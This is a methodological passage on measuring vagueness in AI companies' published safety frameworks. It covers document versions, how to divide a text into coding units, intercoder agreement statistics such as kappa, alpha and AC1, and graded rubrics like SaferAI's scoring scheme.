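The main frameworks include drafts as well as final versions. Two of xAI's five labelled versions are drafts, published ten days apart in February 2025. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI's draft had specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. A collection of only final texts would not show that the thresholds had been removed. Coders can keep drafts for comparisons over time but leave them out of any average meant to describe current promises, since a draft arguably binds nobody. The codebook also needs a rule for doubtful labels, since OpenAI called its first framework a "beta".

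For the 2024 framework of Naver, a South Korean company, Zhu worked from an English summary page that contains only 17 commitments. Zhu warns that comparing this page with the 2026 text overcounts additions, because some commitments that look new may just have been left out of the summary. Zhu describes the English page as the only public form of the 2024 version, but the study's file list also includes two Korean pages with the same date. Someone who reads Korean could check whether those pages contain more than the summary.

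Translation can also change how binding a sentence looks. Naver's English summary says that language models "should be subject to periodic reviews". Zhu's obligation ladder has no level for "should", and a translator might use the word for either a duty or a recommendation. Ideally, one Korean speaker would code the original and another would check the coding. If nobody on the project reads Korean, the analyst should report Naver separately and not treat the summary's short length as evidence that the company promised little.

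Most of the nine files that developers replaced without changing the version label had only trivial changes. Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, for instance, and Anthropic added a link. But in a file from March 2025, still labelled version 1.1, Meta deleted the words "match or" from its statement of scope, so the framework no longer covered models that only matched the frontier. It also changed its condition for withholding a model from "a catastrophic outcome" to "a threat scenario". Two researchers could therefore both cite version 1.1 but code different commitments.

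Some replacement files fix faults that would mislead software. Microsoft's original file had broken words, such as "thresh" for "threshold". OpenAI's file from April 2025 repeated a passage in its hidden text layer, so a program extracting the text would find the same claim twice. A file from June doesn't have this fault, but the title page of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives 15 April as the date of the last update, so even a label and a date may not identify a file.

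The remedy is to save every file, record when it was downloaded, and compute a hash, a short string that changes if the file changes. Zhu did this and took fourteen files from the Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of web pages. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, also logs announced and unannounced changes to AI companies' policies.

Some texts are no longer available. Anthropic's compliance framework has had four versions, but the company had withdrawn the first three from its portal by the time Zhu looked. The portal still lists the changes, including a March 2026 revision of the risk tiers in all four risk categories. A coder can record that revision but can't tell whether the tiers became vaguer. The withdrawn versions should count as missing data, because a company's summary of its own changes is a poor substitute for the text.

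Scores also go out of date when companies revise their documents. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks by an international group of experts, compares frameworks in a table that includes DeepMind's version 3.0 and Meta's version 1.1. Both companies published new versions two months later. The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework that Constantin reported will also make existing scores for OpenAI out of date. Researchers who publish scores should therefore state the exact version they scored.

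### Developers with no framework

Stelling and colleagues scored only the twelve companies that had published a framework. They left out the six, including Mistral AI, that had signed the Seoul commitments but had not published one.

Leaving out the six companies that published nothing makes the industry look better. The median score among the twelve that did publish was 18%, but it would have been 13.5% if the other six had been included with scores of zero. Leaving them out also lets a company that expects a bad score avoid it by publishing nothing.

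Giving a company with no framework a zero makes sense if the score measures how much the company has promised, but not if it measures vagueness. The vague share is the number of vague commitments divided by the total number of commitments, so it is undefined when there are none. Entering 0% for Mistral would make it the clearest company in the table, and entering 100% would treat an absence of commitments as vague wording.

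It is better to leave the vague share blank and list the company by name as having no framework. The analyst also has to say which companies the list covers. DeepSeek and Alibaba have published no framework either, but they never signed the Seoul commitments, so they have not broken a promise. IBM's summary of its existing practices is harder to classify, so coders need a rule for whether it counts as a framework.

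### What counts as one unit

Once the texts are fixed, the analyst has to choose the size of the pieces. The table compares five options.

| Unit | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Word | Software can find every one | Most words are neither vague nor exact out of context |
| Sentence | Punctuation settles most boundaries | One sentence can hold several promises, and one promise can run over several sentences |
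| Commitment | It matches what a developer can keep or break | Coders must decide where each promise starts and ends |
| Section | Headings mark the boundaries | A section can mix exact and vague promises |
| Document | There is nothing to cut | One score covers dozens of promises |

Commitments are usually the best unit to code, because the question is whether an outsider could tell that a developer had kept its word. But they are the hardest units to identify. In version 2.2 of its policy, for example, Anthropic planned to audit its security programme and share the findings with management "on an appropriate cadence". It expected this work to include independent validation of its risk assessments, an audit of a sample of its security controls, and "periodic, broadly scoped" testing by outside experts.

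Zhu coded the whole passage as one commitment, but another coder could reasonably count five: the audit, the sharing of findings, the validation, the sample audit and the testing. Suppose a unit is vague if any part of it is vague. Even if the two coders agree about which words are vague, the passage is 100% vague when coded as one unit and 40% vague when coded as five, because only the sharing and the testing contain obviously vague terms.

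A helpful rule is to start a new unit wherever a company could keep one part of a promise and break the rest. Anthropic could share its findings but skip the outside testing, so those are separate units. The rule needs an exception for lists of items under the same duty. Without it, a promise to test for "biological, chemical and cyber risks" would count as three commitments, and a company could raise its count by writing longer lists.

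### Testing the cuts

Dividing a text into units takes judgement, so it needs its own reliability test. Two coders should independently mark the commitments in the same framework before either codes anything for vagueness. Ordinary agreement measures don't work at this stage because they require both coders to have the same list of units.

Krippendorff developed a version of his agreement coefficient, alpha, for this purpose. It treats the text as a line and compares where each coder's units begin and end. The general formula is

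α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the disagreement observed and D_e is the disagreement expected if the coders had placed their units at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In the original version, the disagreement between two overlapping units is the squared distance between their starts plus the squared distance between their ends. Suppose coder A marks a 20-word passage as one commitment.

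- If coder B marks only the first 15 words, the starts match and the ends are 5 words apart. The disagreement is 5² = 25.
- If B splits the passage into two units of 10 words, each differs from A's unit by 10 words at one end. The disagreement is 10² + 10² = 200.
- If B marks nothing, the disagreement is the squared length of A's unit, or 20² = 400.

Trimming a few words from the end of a commitment therefore carries a small penalty, splitting it carries a much larger one, and missing it carries the largest. This ranking is roughly right for a study of vagueness, because a few stray words rarely affect a score but an extra unit changes the denominator.

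Zhu's study didn't include a test of this kind. Its main check on the coding covered all 710 rows, but each new run of the model received the existing list of commitments with the codes removed. The runs could differ on what had happened to a commitment, but not on whether a passage contained one commitment or five. Counts such as 73 for Anthropic's first version and 17 for Naver's summary therefore have no known margin of error. They are still usable, but a gap of three or four commitments between two frameworks may only reflect how someone divided the text.

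A scorer can avoid listing every commitment by asking set questions about the whole document, as Stelling and colleagues did with their 65 criteria. The scorer still has to decide which passages bear on each question, which takes some of the same judgement as listing commitments.

### How the unit changes the result

Zhu's data on revisions show how much the size of the unit affects the result. Zhu checked whether developers' own accounts of their revisions identified each material change and its direction. Of 392 changes counted by commitment, 252 (64%) were unannounced. The unannounced share fell to 49% when Zhu grouped the same changes into 170 sections.

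Most of the drop comes from the rule for combining changes. Zhu counted a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, even if several others were unannounced. When Zhu instead counted a section as unannounced if more than half of its changes were, 58% of sections were unannounced. So about 6 of the 15 percentage points come from counting each section once, however many changes it contains, and the other 9 come from letting one announced change make the whole section count as announced.

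All three figures are correct. According to Zhu, the figure for commitments reflects the experience of a reader interested in one promise, and the figure for sections reflects that of a reader of the whole document. But someone who saw only "64%" could form a different view of how open the companies had been from someone who saw only "49%".

Coding larger units can raise the measured share of vagueness. For example, a framework with 40 commitments, 10 of them vague, is 25% vague when coded by commitment. Suppose the commitments are grouped into ten sections of four, and a section counts as vague if it contains at least one vague commitment. The share is then 30% if the vague commitments are concentrated in three sections, and 100% if there is one in every section. An analyst who reports results by section should therefore state the rule for combining codes and also give the figure by commitment.

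### Why the vague share is not enough

Even with perfectly reliable units, the vague share can mislead when frameworks differ in length. Here are two invented ones.

| | Framework A | Framework B |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | 20 | 60 |
| Vague | 5 | 30 |
| Precise | 15 | 30 |
| Vague share | 25% | 50% |

A is much clearer than B by vague share, because three quarters of its commitments are precise, compared with half of B's. But B ranks first by number of precise commitments, with twice as many as A, so an auditor could hold its developer to more.

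A developer can inflate its number of precise commitments by writing one duty as several small steps. The number also doesn't show which topics the commitments cover. Suppose A's 15 precise commitments cover eight of the ten topics that SB 53 requires, while all 30 of B's concern computer security. An auditor could check more of B's commitments but would learn about only one topic.

An analyst should therefore report the total number of commitments, the number and share that are vague, and the number that are precise. The report should also give how many required topics have at least one precise commitment, how many have only vague ones, and how many the framework omits. The analyst should publish the list of units so that a reader who would have divided the text differently can recalculate the figures.

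## Measuring whether coders agree

Percent agreement is the share of commitments to which two coders gave the same code. It can be high even if the coders ignore the text. Suppose each coder labels commitments at random, choosing "exact" 90% of the time and "vague" 10% of the time. On average, they will both choose "exact" for 81% of the commitments and "vague" for 1%, so they will agree on 82%.

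Chance-corrected coefficients subtract this kind of agreement. Most of them have the form

(p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for anything worse. The coefficients differ mainly in how they estimate p_e, and the choice can decide whether the same data look reliable or not.

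### How each coefficient estimates chance

Scott's pi, from 1955, pools the two coders' codes. If "vague" makes up a share p of all the codes they assigned, then

p_e = p² + (1 − p)².

With more than two codes, p_e is the sum of the squared shares.

Cohen's kappa, from 1960, keeps the coders separate. If coder A uses "vague" at rate a and coder B uses it at rate b, then

p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

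Kappa is better known than pi, but Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) object in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* that systematic disagreement can raise kappa. If two coders agree on 70 of 100 commitments, each marks 50 as vague, and their 30 disagreements split evenly, pi and kappa are both 0.40. Another pair also agrees on 70, but in all 30 disagreements coder A says "vague" and coder B says "exact", so A marks 65 as vague and B marks 35. Pi is still 0.40, but kappa rises to 0.45. For a study that reports the share of vague commitments, the second pair is clearly worse, because the result could be 35% or 65% depending on who did the coding.

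Krippendorff's alpha counts disagreements instead of matches. It has the same general form, 1 − D_o / D_e, as his measure for comparing where coders cut a text. With two coders and two codes it becomes

α = 1 − (n − 1)d / (n_v × n_e),

where d is the number of units on which the coders disagree, n is the number of codes they assigned (two per unit), and n_v and n_e are the numbers of "vague" and "exact" codes. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example with ten items and two observers who match on six of them. They put 14 of their 20 codes in one category and 6 in the other, so alpha is 1 − (19 × 4)/(14 × 6), or about 0.10. Agreement of 60% was barely better than chance.

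For two coders and unranked codes, alpha is only (1 − π)/2N higher than pi, where N is the number of units. With 33 units and a pi of 0.59, the difference is about 0.006.

AC1 starts from a different idea about what chance agreement is. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumes that coders guess only some of the time. For a match to be due to chance, at least one coder must be guessing, and with two codes a guess matches half the time. Gwet estimates how often coders guess from how evenly they use the codes, with the expression 4p(1 − p). This equals 1 when they use both codes equally and approaches 0 when one code dominates. Multiplying by one half gives

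p_e = 2p(1 − p).

With q codes, p_e is the sum of p(1 − p) over all the codes, divided by q − 1.

| Coefficient | Basis of the chance figure | More than two coders | Missing codes | Ranked codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | No correction | By averaging pairs | By averaging the pairs available | No |
| Scott's pi | Both coders' codes, pooled | In Fleiss's extension | No | No |
| Cohen's kappa | Each coder's own rates | In extensions such as Conger's | No | No |
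| Weighted kappa | Each coder's own rates, with part credit | No | No | Yes |
| Krippendorff's alpha | All codes, pooled | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gwet's AC1 | How evenly coders use the codes | Yes | Yes | In a weighted form, AC2 |

Fleiss called his extension of pi "kappa", so a paper that reports "Fleiss' kappa" is reporting a relative of pi.

### Ranked codes and missing codes

On the obligation ladder, a coder who puts a "will" sentence on the second rung has made a smaller mistake than one who puts it on the fourth. Weighted kappa, which Cohen published in 1968, gives part credit for near misses. A common scheme for a four-rung ladder gives each pair of codes a credit of

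w = 1 − (rungs apart)² / 9.

Coders one rung apart on a unit get a credit of 0.89, coders two rungs apart get 0.56, and coders three rungs apart get 0. The average credit over all units replaces p_o. For p_e, the analyst calculates the average credit the coders would get if they assigned codes at random but each kept their own rate for each code.

The ordinal version of alpha also gives more weight to large disagreements than to small ones, but it bases the distance between two rungs on how often the coders used them. The analyst adds up the codes on the two rungs and any rungs between them, subtracts half the codes on the two end rungs, and squares the result. Suppose the coders put 60 codes on the top rung, 20 on the second, 15 on the third and 5 on the fourth. Before squaring, the result is 60 + 20 − 40 = 40 for the top two rungs and 15 + 5 − 10 = 10 for the bottom two. Squaring gives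 1,600 and 100, so confusing "will" with "aim to" counts 16 times as much as confusing "may" with "recommend".

Gwet (2015) argues in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient* that weights like these depend on the sample and are hard to interpret, and proposes fixed weights instead. The criticism seems fair for frameworks, since two studies could penalise the same mistake differently just because one included more firmly worded documents.

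Treating codes as ranked can change measured agreement a lot. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five observers rated 40 newspaper articles on how they portrayed a political challenger, using four steps from "sure loser" to "likely winner". Alpha was 0.76 with the steps treated as ranked and 0.48 with them treated as unrelated categories, because most disagreements were only one step apart. An analyst should therefore decide, before seeing the results, whether the codes have an order. The rungs of the obligation ladder have one, but "exact", "vague" and "absent" arguably don't, since a missing deadline isn't just a very vague one.

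Alpha handles missing codes by using whatever pairs of codes each unit has. A unit coded by three people contributes three pairs, and a unit coded by only one person drops out. If only one person on a project can read Naver's Korean documents, the project can still calculate alpha for the other developers' documents, but the result won't measure how reliable the Korean coding is.

### A skewed example

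Two coders sort 200 commitments. Each marks 186 of them (93%) as exact and 14 (7%) as vague.

| | B: exact | B: vague | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: exact | 179 | 7 | 186 |
| A: vague | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Total | 186 | 14 | 200 |

They agree on 179 + 7 = 186 commitments, which is 93%.

For kappa, the expected agreement is 0.93² + 0.07² = 0.8698. Kappa is therefore (0.93 − 0.8698)/(1 − 0.8698) = 0.0602/0.1302, or about 0.46. Pi is the same because the coders used "vague" equally often. Alpha is 1 − (399 × 14)/(14 × 2 × 372), which also rounds to 0.46.

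For AC1, the expected agreement is 2 × 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.1302, so AC1 is (0.93 − 0.1302)/(1 − 0.1302) = 0.7998/0.8698, or about 0.92.

The two chance figures, 0.8698 and 0.1302, add up to 1, as the figures for pi and AC1 always do when there are two codes. As one code becomes more common, pi's estimate of chance agreement rises towards 1 and AC1's falls towards 0. If the coders had used both codes equally often and still agreed on 93% of units, both chance figures would have been 0.5 and all these coefficients would have been about 0.86. The result depends heavily on how common each code is, which statisticians call the prevalence problem.

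The table of counts is more informative than any of the coefficients. When one coder marks a commitment as exact, the other agrees 96% of the time, compared with only half the time for vague. Kappa is low because the coders often disagree when one of them uses the vague code, and AC1 is high because that code is rare.

How much this matters depends on what the analyst wants to claim. Both coders put the vague share at 7%, so that figure is the same whichever coder is used. But a list naming the vague commitments would be unreliable, because only seven of the 14 on one coder's list are also on the other's.

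### The same pattern in a real study

Zhu's study of framework revisions includes a very similar case. New instances of a language model recoded the 249 rows on which earlier runs had disputed a code, without seeing any previous answers. The results for the three main questions were as follows.

| Question | Raw agreement | Alpha | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the change material? | 93% | 0.43 | 0.18 to 0.64 |
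| What happened to the commitment? | 83% | 0.78 | 0.71 to 0.83 |
| Did the developer announce the change? | 75% | 0.61 | 0.51 to 0.70 |

The question with the highest raw agreement has the lowest alpha. Zhu explains that 93% of these rows were material, so the coders could match very often by chance. The figures imply that the agreement expected by chance was about 88% for this question but only about 23% for the question about what happened to the commitment, where the coders had six codes and spread their answers more widely.

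The alpha of 0.43 comes from disagreement on about 17 of the 249 rows. It does not show that the coders were unable to recognise a material change. The evidence is weaker on whether they could recognise an immaterial one, because the sample had so few.

The 249 rows were also the hard, disputed cases, whereas Hayes and Krippendorff recommend testing reliability on a random or nearly random sample of units. Across all 710 rows, the earlier runs had agreed with one another on materiality with an alpha of 0.92 to 0.94, but that figure has its own problem because the coders were copies of the same model.

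### The dispute over which coefficient is right

Krippendorff regards a low alpha in a skewed sample as correct because, if nearly every unit gets the same code, the data contain little evidence that the coders can tell the codes apart. Feng and Zhao (2016), in *Do Not Force Agreement*, report and reject this argument, arguing that high agreement can produce a low alpha even in samples that contain enough variation by Krippendorff's own test.

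Gwet gives a more extreme example than the one above. Two raters look for a trait in 125 people and agree that 118 have it. Of the other seven, one rater marks five as lacking the trait and the other rater marks the remaining two, so they never agree on a negative case. Agreement is 94.4%, but pi is −0.03. Gwet finds this absurd, since raters who agree so often should count as reliable. AC1 for the same table is 0.94.

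But the raters gave seven negative verdicts between them and disagreed on every item that received one. If the trait were "exact" and the negatives were vague commitments, the coders would not have agreed on a single vague commitment. A score of 0.94 would hide their failure to identify vague commitments reliably, which is what the study needed them to do.

Gwet's case for AC1 also rests on a model of how people guess. In the model, coders are always right unless they are guessing, and when they guess, they pick each code equally often. A person coding frameworks probably behaves differently. After 50 exact commitments in a row, a coder who is unsure about the next one may well write "exact" again. Two coders with this habit would match on many doubtful units, and AC1 would count most of those matches as real agreement.

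Critics make a similar complaint about alpha. In *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*, Zhao, Liu and Deng examined the assumptions behind 22 measures. A follow-up, *We Agreed to Measure Agreement*, restates their conclusion that every measure rests on at least one unrealistic assumption about coders, and that alpha rests on more of them than any other. Krippendorff had answered that most of their discoveries were "artifacts of being led astray by strange, almost conspiratorial uses of language".

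Part of the disagreement is about what reliability means. Krippendorff defines it as whether researchers can rely on the data, while Feng and Zhao define it as whether coders give consistent results. Feng and Zhao also point to an experiment and a simulation in which alpha's estimate of chance agreement fell as the coding task got harder, although one would expect people to guess more when they are less sure. AC1's estimate rose, as expected. They add that when coding is easy, chance plays so little part that percent agreement is a better measure than its reputation suggests.

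Later researchers have mostly argued against using alpha when some codes are used much more often than others. In *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?*, Quarfoot and Levine favour AC2 and the Brennan-Prediger coefficient, based on simulations. In *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators*, Zhao (2024) argues that kappa and alpha both approximate true reliability poorly.

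The Brennan-Prediger coefficient sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of codes. In the skewed example it equals 0.86, and prevalence has no effect on it. Hayes and Krippendorff object that an unused code can inflate the coefficient. If the codebook had a third code that neither coder ever chose, expected agreement would fall from one half to one third and the coefficient would rise to about 0.90, even though every answer stayed the same.

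For a study of vagueness, alpha is probably still the best single figure, because it falls when coders fail to distinguish vague commitments from exact ones, even if one kind is rare. The analyst should also publish the full table of counts, so that readers who prefer AC1 can calculate it, and report the agreement on each code separately. The analyst should choose the main coefficient before looking at the data, because when the coefficients are as far apart as 0.46 and 0.92, it is very tempting to pick the higher one afterwards.

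### Cut-offs

Krippendorff usually advises relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.800, and drawing only tentative conclusions from an alpha between 0.667 and 0.800. These limits started as a working rule in a study of television in the 1960s. Many researchers treat the two numbers as fixed, although Krippendorff has also written that the right standard depends on how serious the consequences of being wrong would be.

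The other popular scale comes from a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch. It labels a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch called the divisions arbitrary.

Neither scale adjusts for which coefficient the analyst used. The coders in the skewed example have "moderate" agreement by kappa, but their AC1 would count as "almost perfect" on the same scale. Their alpha is below Krippendorff's lower limit, while their AC1 would be above the upper one.

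A cut-off also can't separate harmless errors from damaging ones. Suppose the true vague shares of two frameworks are 25% and 35%, and each coder gets 10% of the commitments wrong at random. The measured shares will average 30% and 38%, so the gap shrinks from ten points to eight but the order is right. If the coders' errors are independent, kappa will be about 0.57 for the first framework and 0.62 for the second. Both are below the 0.667 limit, even though the comparison is still roughly right. The same number of errors could reverse the ranking if they all favoured one company.

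A better way to use a minimum is to estimate how likely the true alpha is to fall below it. In the newspaper example, where alpha was 0.76, Hayes and Krippendorff estimated a 1% chance that the true value was below 0.70 and a 95% chance that it was below 0.80. They consider it irrelevant whether alpha is significantly greater than zero, since coders can easily agree more often than they would by chance and still be too inconsistent to trust.

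### What a few dozen units can show

Estimates like these need an interval around alpha, which analysts usually get by bootstrapping. A computer picks a unit at random, records the codes it received and returns it to the pool, repeating this until it has drawn as many units as there were originally. Some units will turn up several times and others not at all. The computer calculates alpha for this new sample, then repeats the whole process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Hayes and Krippendorff use a variant that draws pairs of judgements instead of whole units, and find little benefit in going beyond 10,000 repetitions.

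Zhu had two other language models code a sample of fifty units. On 33 of these, the coder had to decide whether the developer had announced a change fully, partially or not at all. One model agreed with Zhu's codes at an alpha of 0.59, with a 95% interval of 0.30 to 0.82, so the true agreement could be anywhere from "fair" to "almost perfect" by Landis and Koch's labels. The other model's alpha was 0.60, with an interval of 0.34 to 0.81.

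Such an interval narrows roughly with the square root of the number of units. Zhu's recoding of disputed rows applied the same question to 211 rows, and the interval was 0.19 wide instead of 0.52, close to what the square-root rule predicts. For a width of 0.10, an analyst would need nearly 900 units, more than the 710 in Zhu's entire study.

Rare codes make the problem worse. If 7% of commitments are vague, a random sample of 30 has about an 11% chance of containing none. If both coders then mark everything as exact, they agree perfectly, but alpha is undefined because expected disagreement is zero.

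The bootstrap can also understate uncertainty when coders never disagree. One of Zhu's two models matched the existing codes on materiality in all fifty units, for an alpha of 1.00. Since every unit is a match, every resample contains only matches, and the interval has zero width. Yet fifty matches in a random sample are compatible with a true disagreement rate as high as about 6%, which in a skewed set could mean an alpha near 0.5.

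Even the wide interval on the 33 units may be too narrow, because the bootstrap treats the units as independent. Commitments from the same document share an author, definitions and favourite phrases. If "appropriate" occurs in 15 of a company's commitments and the coders differ on whether it is vague, that one disagreement may be counted 15 times.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If each document supplies m units and the correlation between units from the same document is ρ, then n units are worth about

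n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten commitments from each of twelve frameworks and a correlation of 0.1, the 120 units are worth about 63. At a correlation of 0.3 they are worth only 32. The usual remedy is to have the computer draw whole documents instead of single units, but with twelve documents even that is rough.

The coders are also a sample if the analyst wants to claim that other people would code the texts the same way. Gwet illustrates this with a small dataset of Krippendorff's, in which four observers coded twelve units and alpha is 0.74. The confidence interval runs from 0.42 to 1 if only these four observers are of interest, and from 0.31 to 1 if they are treated as a sample of all coders. Two coders give almost no information about how a third would code the texts.

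In a small collection of a few hundred commitments, two people can code every one, so the analyst doesn't need to estimate their agreement from a sample. The resulting coefficient is an exact measure of these coders' agreement on these texts. The analyst needs a confidence interval only for claims about how the codebook would perform with new documents or new coders.

### Who the coders are

All of these calculations assume that the coders worked independently. Hayes and Krippendorff add that coders should follow the same written instructions and be the kind of people other researchers could also recruit. The person who wrote the codebook is a poor choice of coder because they know what they meant by it. If the codebook's author and an assistant disagree about how to code "periodically", the author can rely on an intention that isn't in the codebook. Using two outsiders is a much better test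 of whether the written rules are sufficient.

Zhu's results show that agreement can mean little when coders are alike. Three runs of one model agreed with each other on whether developers had announced their changes, with an alpha of 0.86. But their agreement with Zhu's codes was only 0.69 to 0.71, because all three used the "partially announced" code far more often than Zhu had. On the 33 units, the two models in the fifty-unit test also agreed more with each other (0.79) than with Zhu (about 0.60).

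The models' agreement did not settle the question. Repeated runs of one model mainly test stability, or whether the same coder gives the same answer twice. Reproducibility, or whether different coders give the same answer, is a harder test. The two later models differed from the original, but all three belong to Anthropic's Claude family and could share the same misreadings. Human coders can also share misreadings, so agreement between a lawyer and an engineer working only from the written rules is more convincing than agreement between two students of the same supervisor.

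After comparing the runs with the existing codes, Zhu re-examined the disputed rows and changed many of them. Agreement between the runs and the final codes then rose to about 0.85. The increase may well reflect better coding, but it isn't an independent test, because the disagreements had prompted the changes. The reliability figure to report is the one from before any reconciliation.

Coders need to practice on passages outside the test sample, and discussing their mistakes will improve both the coders and the codebook. But if training goes on long enough, they will develop habits that no reader of the codebook could reproduce, so anything they agree on in training should go into the written rules. The rules should stay fixed once the test begins. If the test leads to a new rule, the coders need to be tested again on a fresh sample.

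Coders may also be biased by their opinions of the companies. Someone who distrusts xAI might read "appropriate safeguards" as evasive in its framework and as sensible flexibility in Anthropic's. Alpha won't detect this bias if both coders share it. To guard against it, the analyst has to hide the company names and replace other identifying terms, such as "Responsible Scaling Officer" (Anthropic) and "Critical Capability Level" (Google DeepMind), with neutral ones.

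Coders need to search a whole framework for definitions before calling a term vague, which makes it hard to hide which company wrote it. As a compromise, an assistant could attach the relevant definitions to each commitment, then shuffle commitments from different companies together. Experts will still recognise some of the texts, and language models that saw them in training may too. Asking coders to guess the company after they finish would show how well the source was hidden. Zhu's "blind" recoding hid only the earlier codes from the models, which still had the documents.

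### Researchers who report a coefficient and researchers who refuse

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, took a fairly typical approach to coding company policies. They studied what AI vendors tell security researchers about reporting flaws and divided the relevant text into 422 units. Two of them independently coded a random sample of 100 units and reached a kappa of 0.816. They discussed their differences and refined the codebook, and then one of them coded the rest.

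The kappa is respectable, but it measures agreement between two coders working separately with the codebook before its final revision. Three quarters of the units were each coded by one person, using slightly different rules. Piao and colleagues also sorted the documents' sections using a scheme taken mostly from earlier research. They didn't test agreement on the older categories because the scheme was already established, but a codebook that worked for one team on one set of texts can fail with another, so reliability has to be tested again each time. For the categories they added, they relied on discussion, arguing that clear headings left little to interpret. This argument is more persuasive, though clear headings would also have made a test quick.

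Other researchers reject coefficients on principle. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Governance of Intimacy*, studied the privacy policies and terms of service of six romantic AI platforms. Two of them independently coded every document, and the rest of the team checked passages and joined discussions of the difficult ones. They deliberately did not calculate a reliability coefficient, explaining that their approach was interpretivist and based on consensus.

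This approach is most justified when researchers are still working out their categories. A disagreement may then show that two coders noticed different things in a passage, and discussing it will be more useful than counting it. The team also has no fixed set of rules to test while it is rewriting the codebook every week. Anyone developing a codebook for vagueness should expect to spend some time working this way.

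It is less convincing for factual classifications. Zhan and colleagues also report which types of data each platform says it collects, and they report that only three of the six offer any way to refuse the use of conversations for training. Readers could reasonably want to know how often two coders gave the same answer for the same policy. The team already had two independent sets of codes, so the calculation would have taken little extra work.

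The vague share of a framework depends on the same sort of factual classification, so a team that reports it as a percentage should test whether its coders agree. The coders can still settle the final codes by discussion, as long as they save their independent answers first.

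## Graded rubrics scored by consensus

A rubric is a list of criteria with a scale for grading each one. Raters read the whole framework and judge how well it meets each criterion, rather than counting vague commitments. They usually settle the scores by discussion, which is called consensus scoring, whether or not they first score independently. The fullest example is SaferAI's assessment of twelve frameworks, by Stelling and colleagues.

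### Early percentages and letter grades

In 2023, a team led by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh at the University of Cambridge published a rapid review of AI companies' statements about their safety policies, ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The team gave each company a percentage score by checking its statements against 42 practices that the British government had proposed, so the reviewers did not choose the practices themselves. This kind of score depends mainly on how many practices a company writes about, and much less on how precisely it describes them.

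In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung tried to grade quality instead. Only four developers had published a framework when they wrote the paper. The rubric has seven criteria in three categories.

| Category | Criteria | What the grader judges |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility, robustness | Whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the developer followed it |
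| Adherence | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment | Whether the developer is likely to follow it |
| Assurance | Transparency, external scrutiny | Whether outsiders can check |

The criteria are divided into 21 indicators, which are more specific questions, such as whether the framework has adequate safety margins. Graders give each criterion a letter from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). The letter depends on how fully the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room it leaves for improvement, and whether the effort is proportionate to the stakes.

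Vagueness comes under transparency, which has three indicators: clarity (vague wording), comprehensiveness (missing information) and whether the developer gives its reasons. To save time, Alaga and colleagues recommend grading the seven criteria rather than all 21 indicators, so a C for transparency could mean that a framework is vague, incomplete or unexplained. Even clarity doesn't measure vagueness alone, because it requires language that is both precise and free of jargon. Anthropic's "4x or more in Effective Compute", for example, is precise but full of jargon.

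Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to use the rubric:

- In a survey, outside experts, ideally more than 20, grade each framework. The analyst reports the average and the spread.
- In a Delphi study, experts grade the frameworks, read anonymous summaries of each other's reasons, discuss them in a workshop and then revise their grades.
- In an audit, independent experts see confidential documents and interview staff before grading.

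A Delphi study looks like the best choice for measuring vagueness, because the analyst can calculate how far the experts agreed from the grades they gave before the discussion. During the discussion, experts may move towards the most prominent person in the room rather than the best argument. Audits give a fuller picture of safety, but an auditor who has learned from staff what "promptly" means inside the company may stop noticing that the framework never defines it.

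Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that many of their criteria rest on abstract concepts, so different graders may reach different results, especially in the middle of the scale. They call this subjectivity "partly a feature rather than a bug", since nobody can yet specify exactly what a good framework contains, and they encourage others to develop indicators that are easier to assess. They illustrated the rubric with five hypothetical frameworks and did not grade any real ones.

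Alaga and colleagues also advise against a single overall grade. A framework with an F for credibility and robustness would not deserve praise even if it had an A for everything else, but an unweighted average would give it a respectable mark. If graders do want a total, they suggest multiplying the three category scores, each with its own weight. A very low score in any category would then pull the total down sharply. But the weights would not change the ranking, because they would multiply every developer's total by the same number. To make one category count for more, graders would have to raise its score to a power.

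### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI took its 65 criteria from a 2025 risk-management scheme that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Three of the people who wrote that scheme also worked on the assessment. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Stelling and colleagues call the benchmark aspirational, so the low scores were partly to be expected.

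Each criterion has a checklist of things the framework should contain. The rater compares the framework with the checklist and picks one of seven scores.

| Score | What it means |
|---|---|
| 0% | The framework doesn't mention the matter |
| 10% | A minimal reference with almost no detail |
| 25% | Partly addressed, with sparse detail |
| 50% | Decent information, but important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail and only minor gaps |
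| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including unusual cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

The steps between scores are smaller at the ends of the scale than in the middle. The stated reason is that distinguishing silence from a passing mention takes more precision than distinguishing two moderately good answers. This helps a study of omissions, because 0% and 10% remain separate scores. It helps less with vagueness, because many partly exact commitments will fall between 25% and 75%, where only three scores are available.

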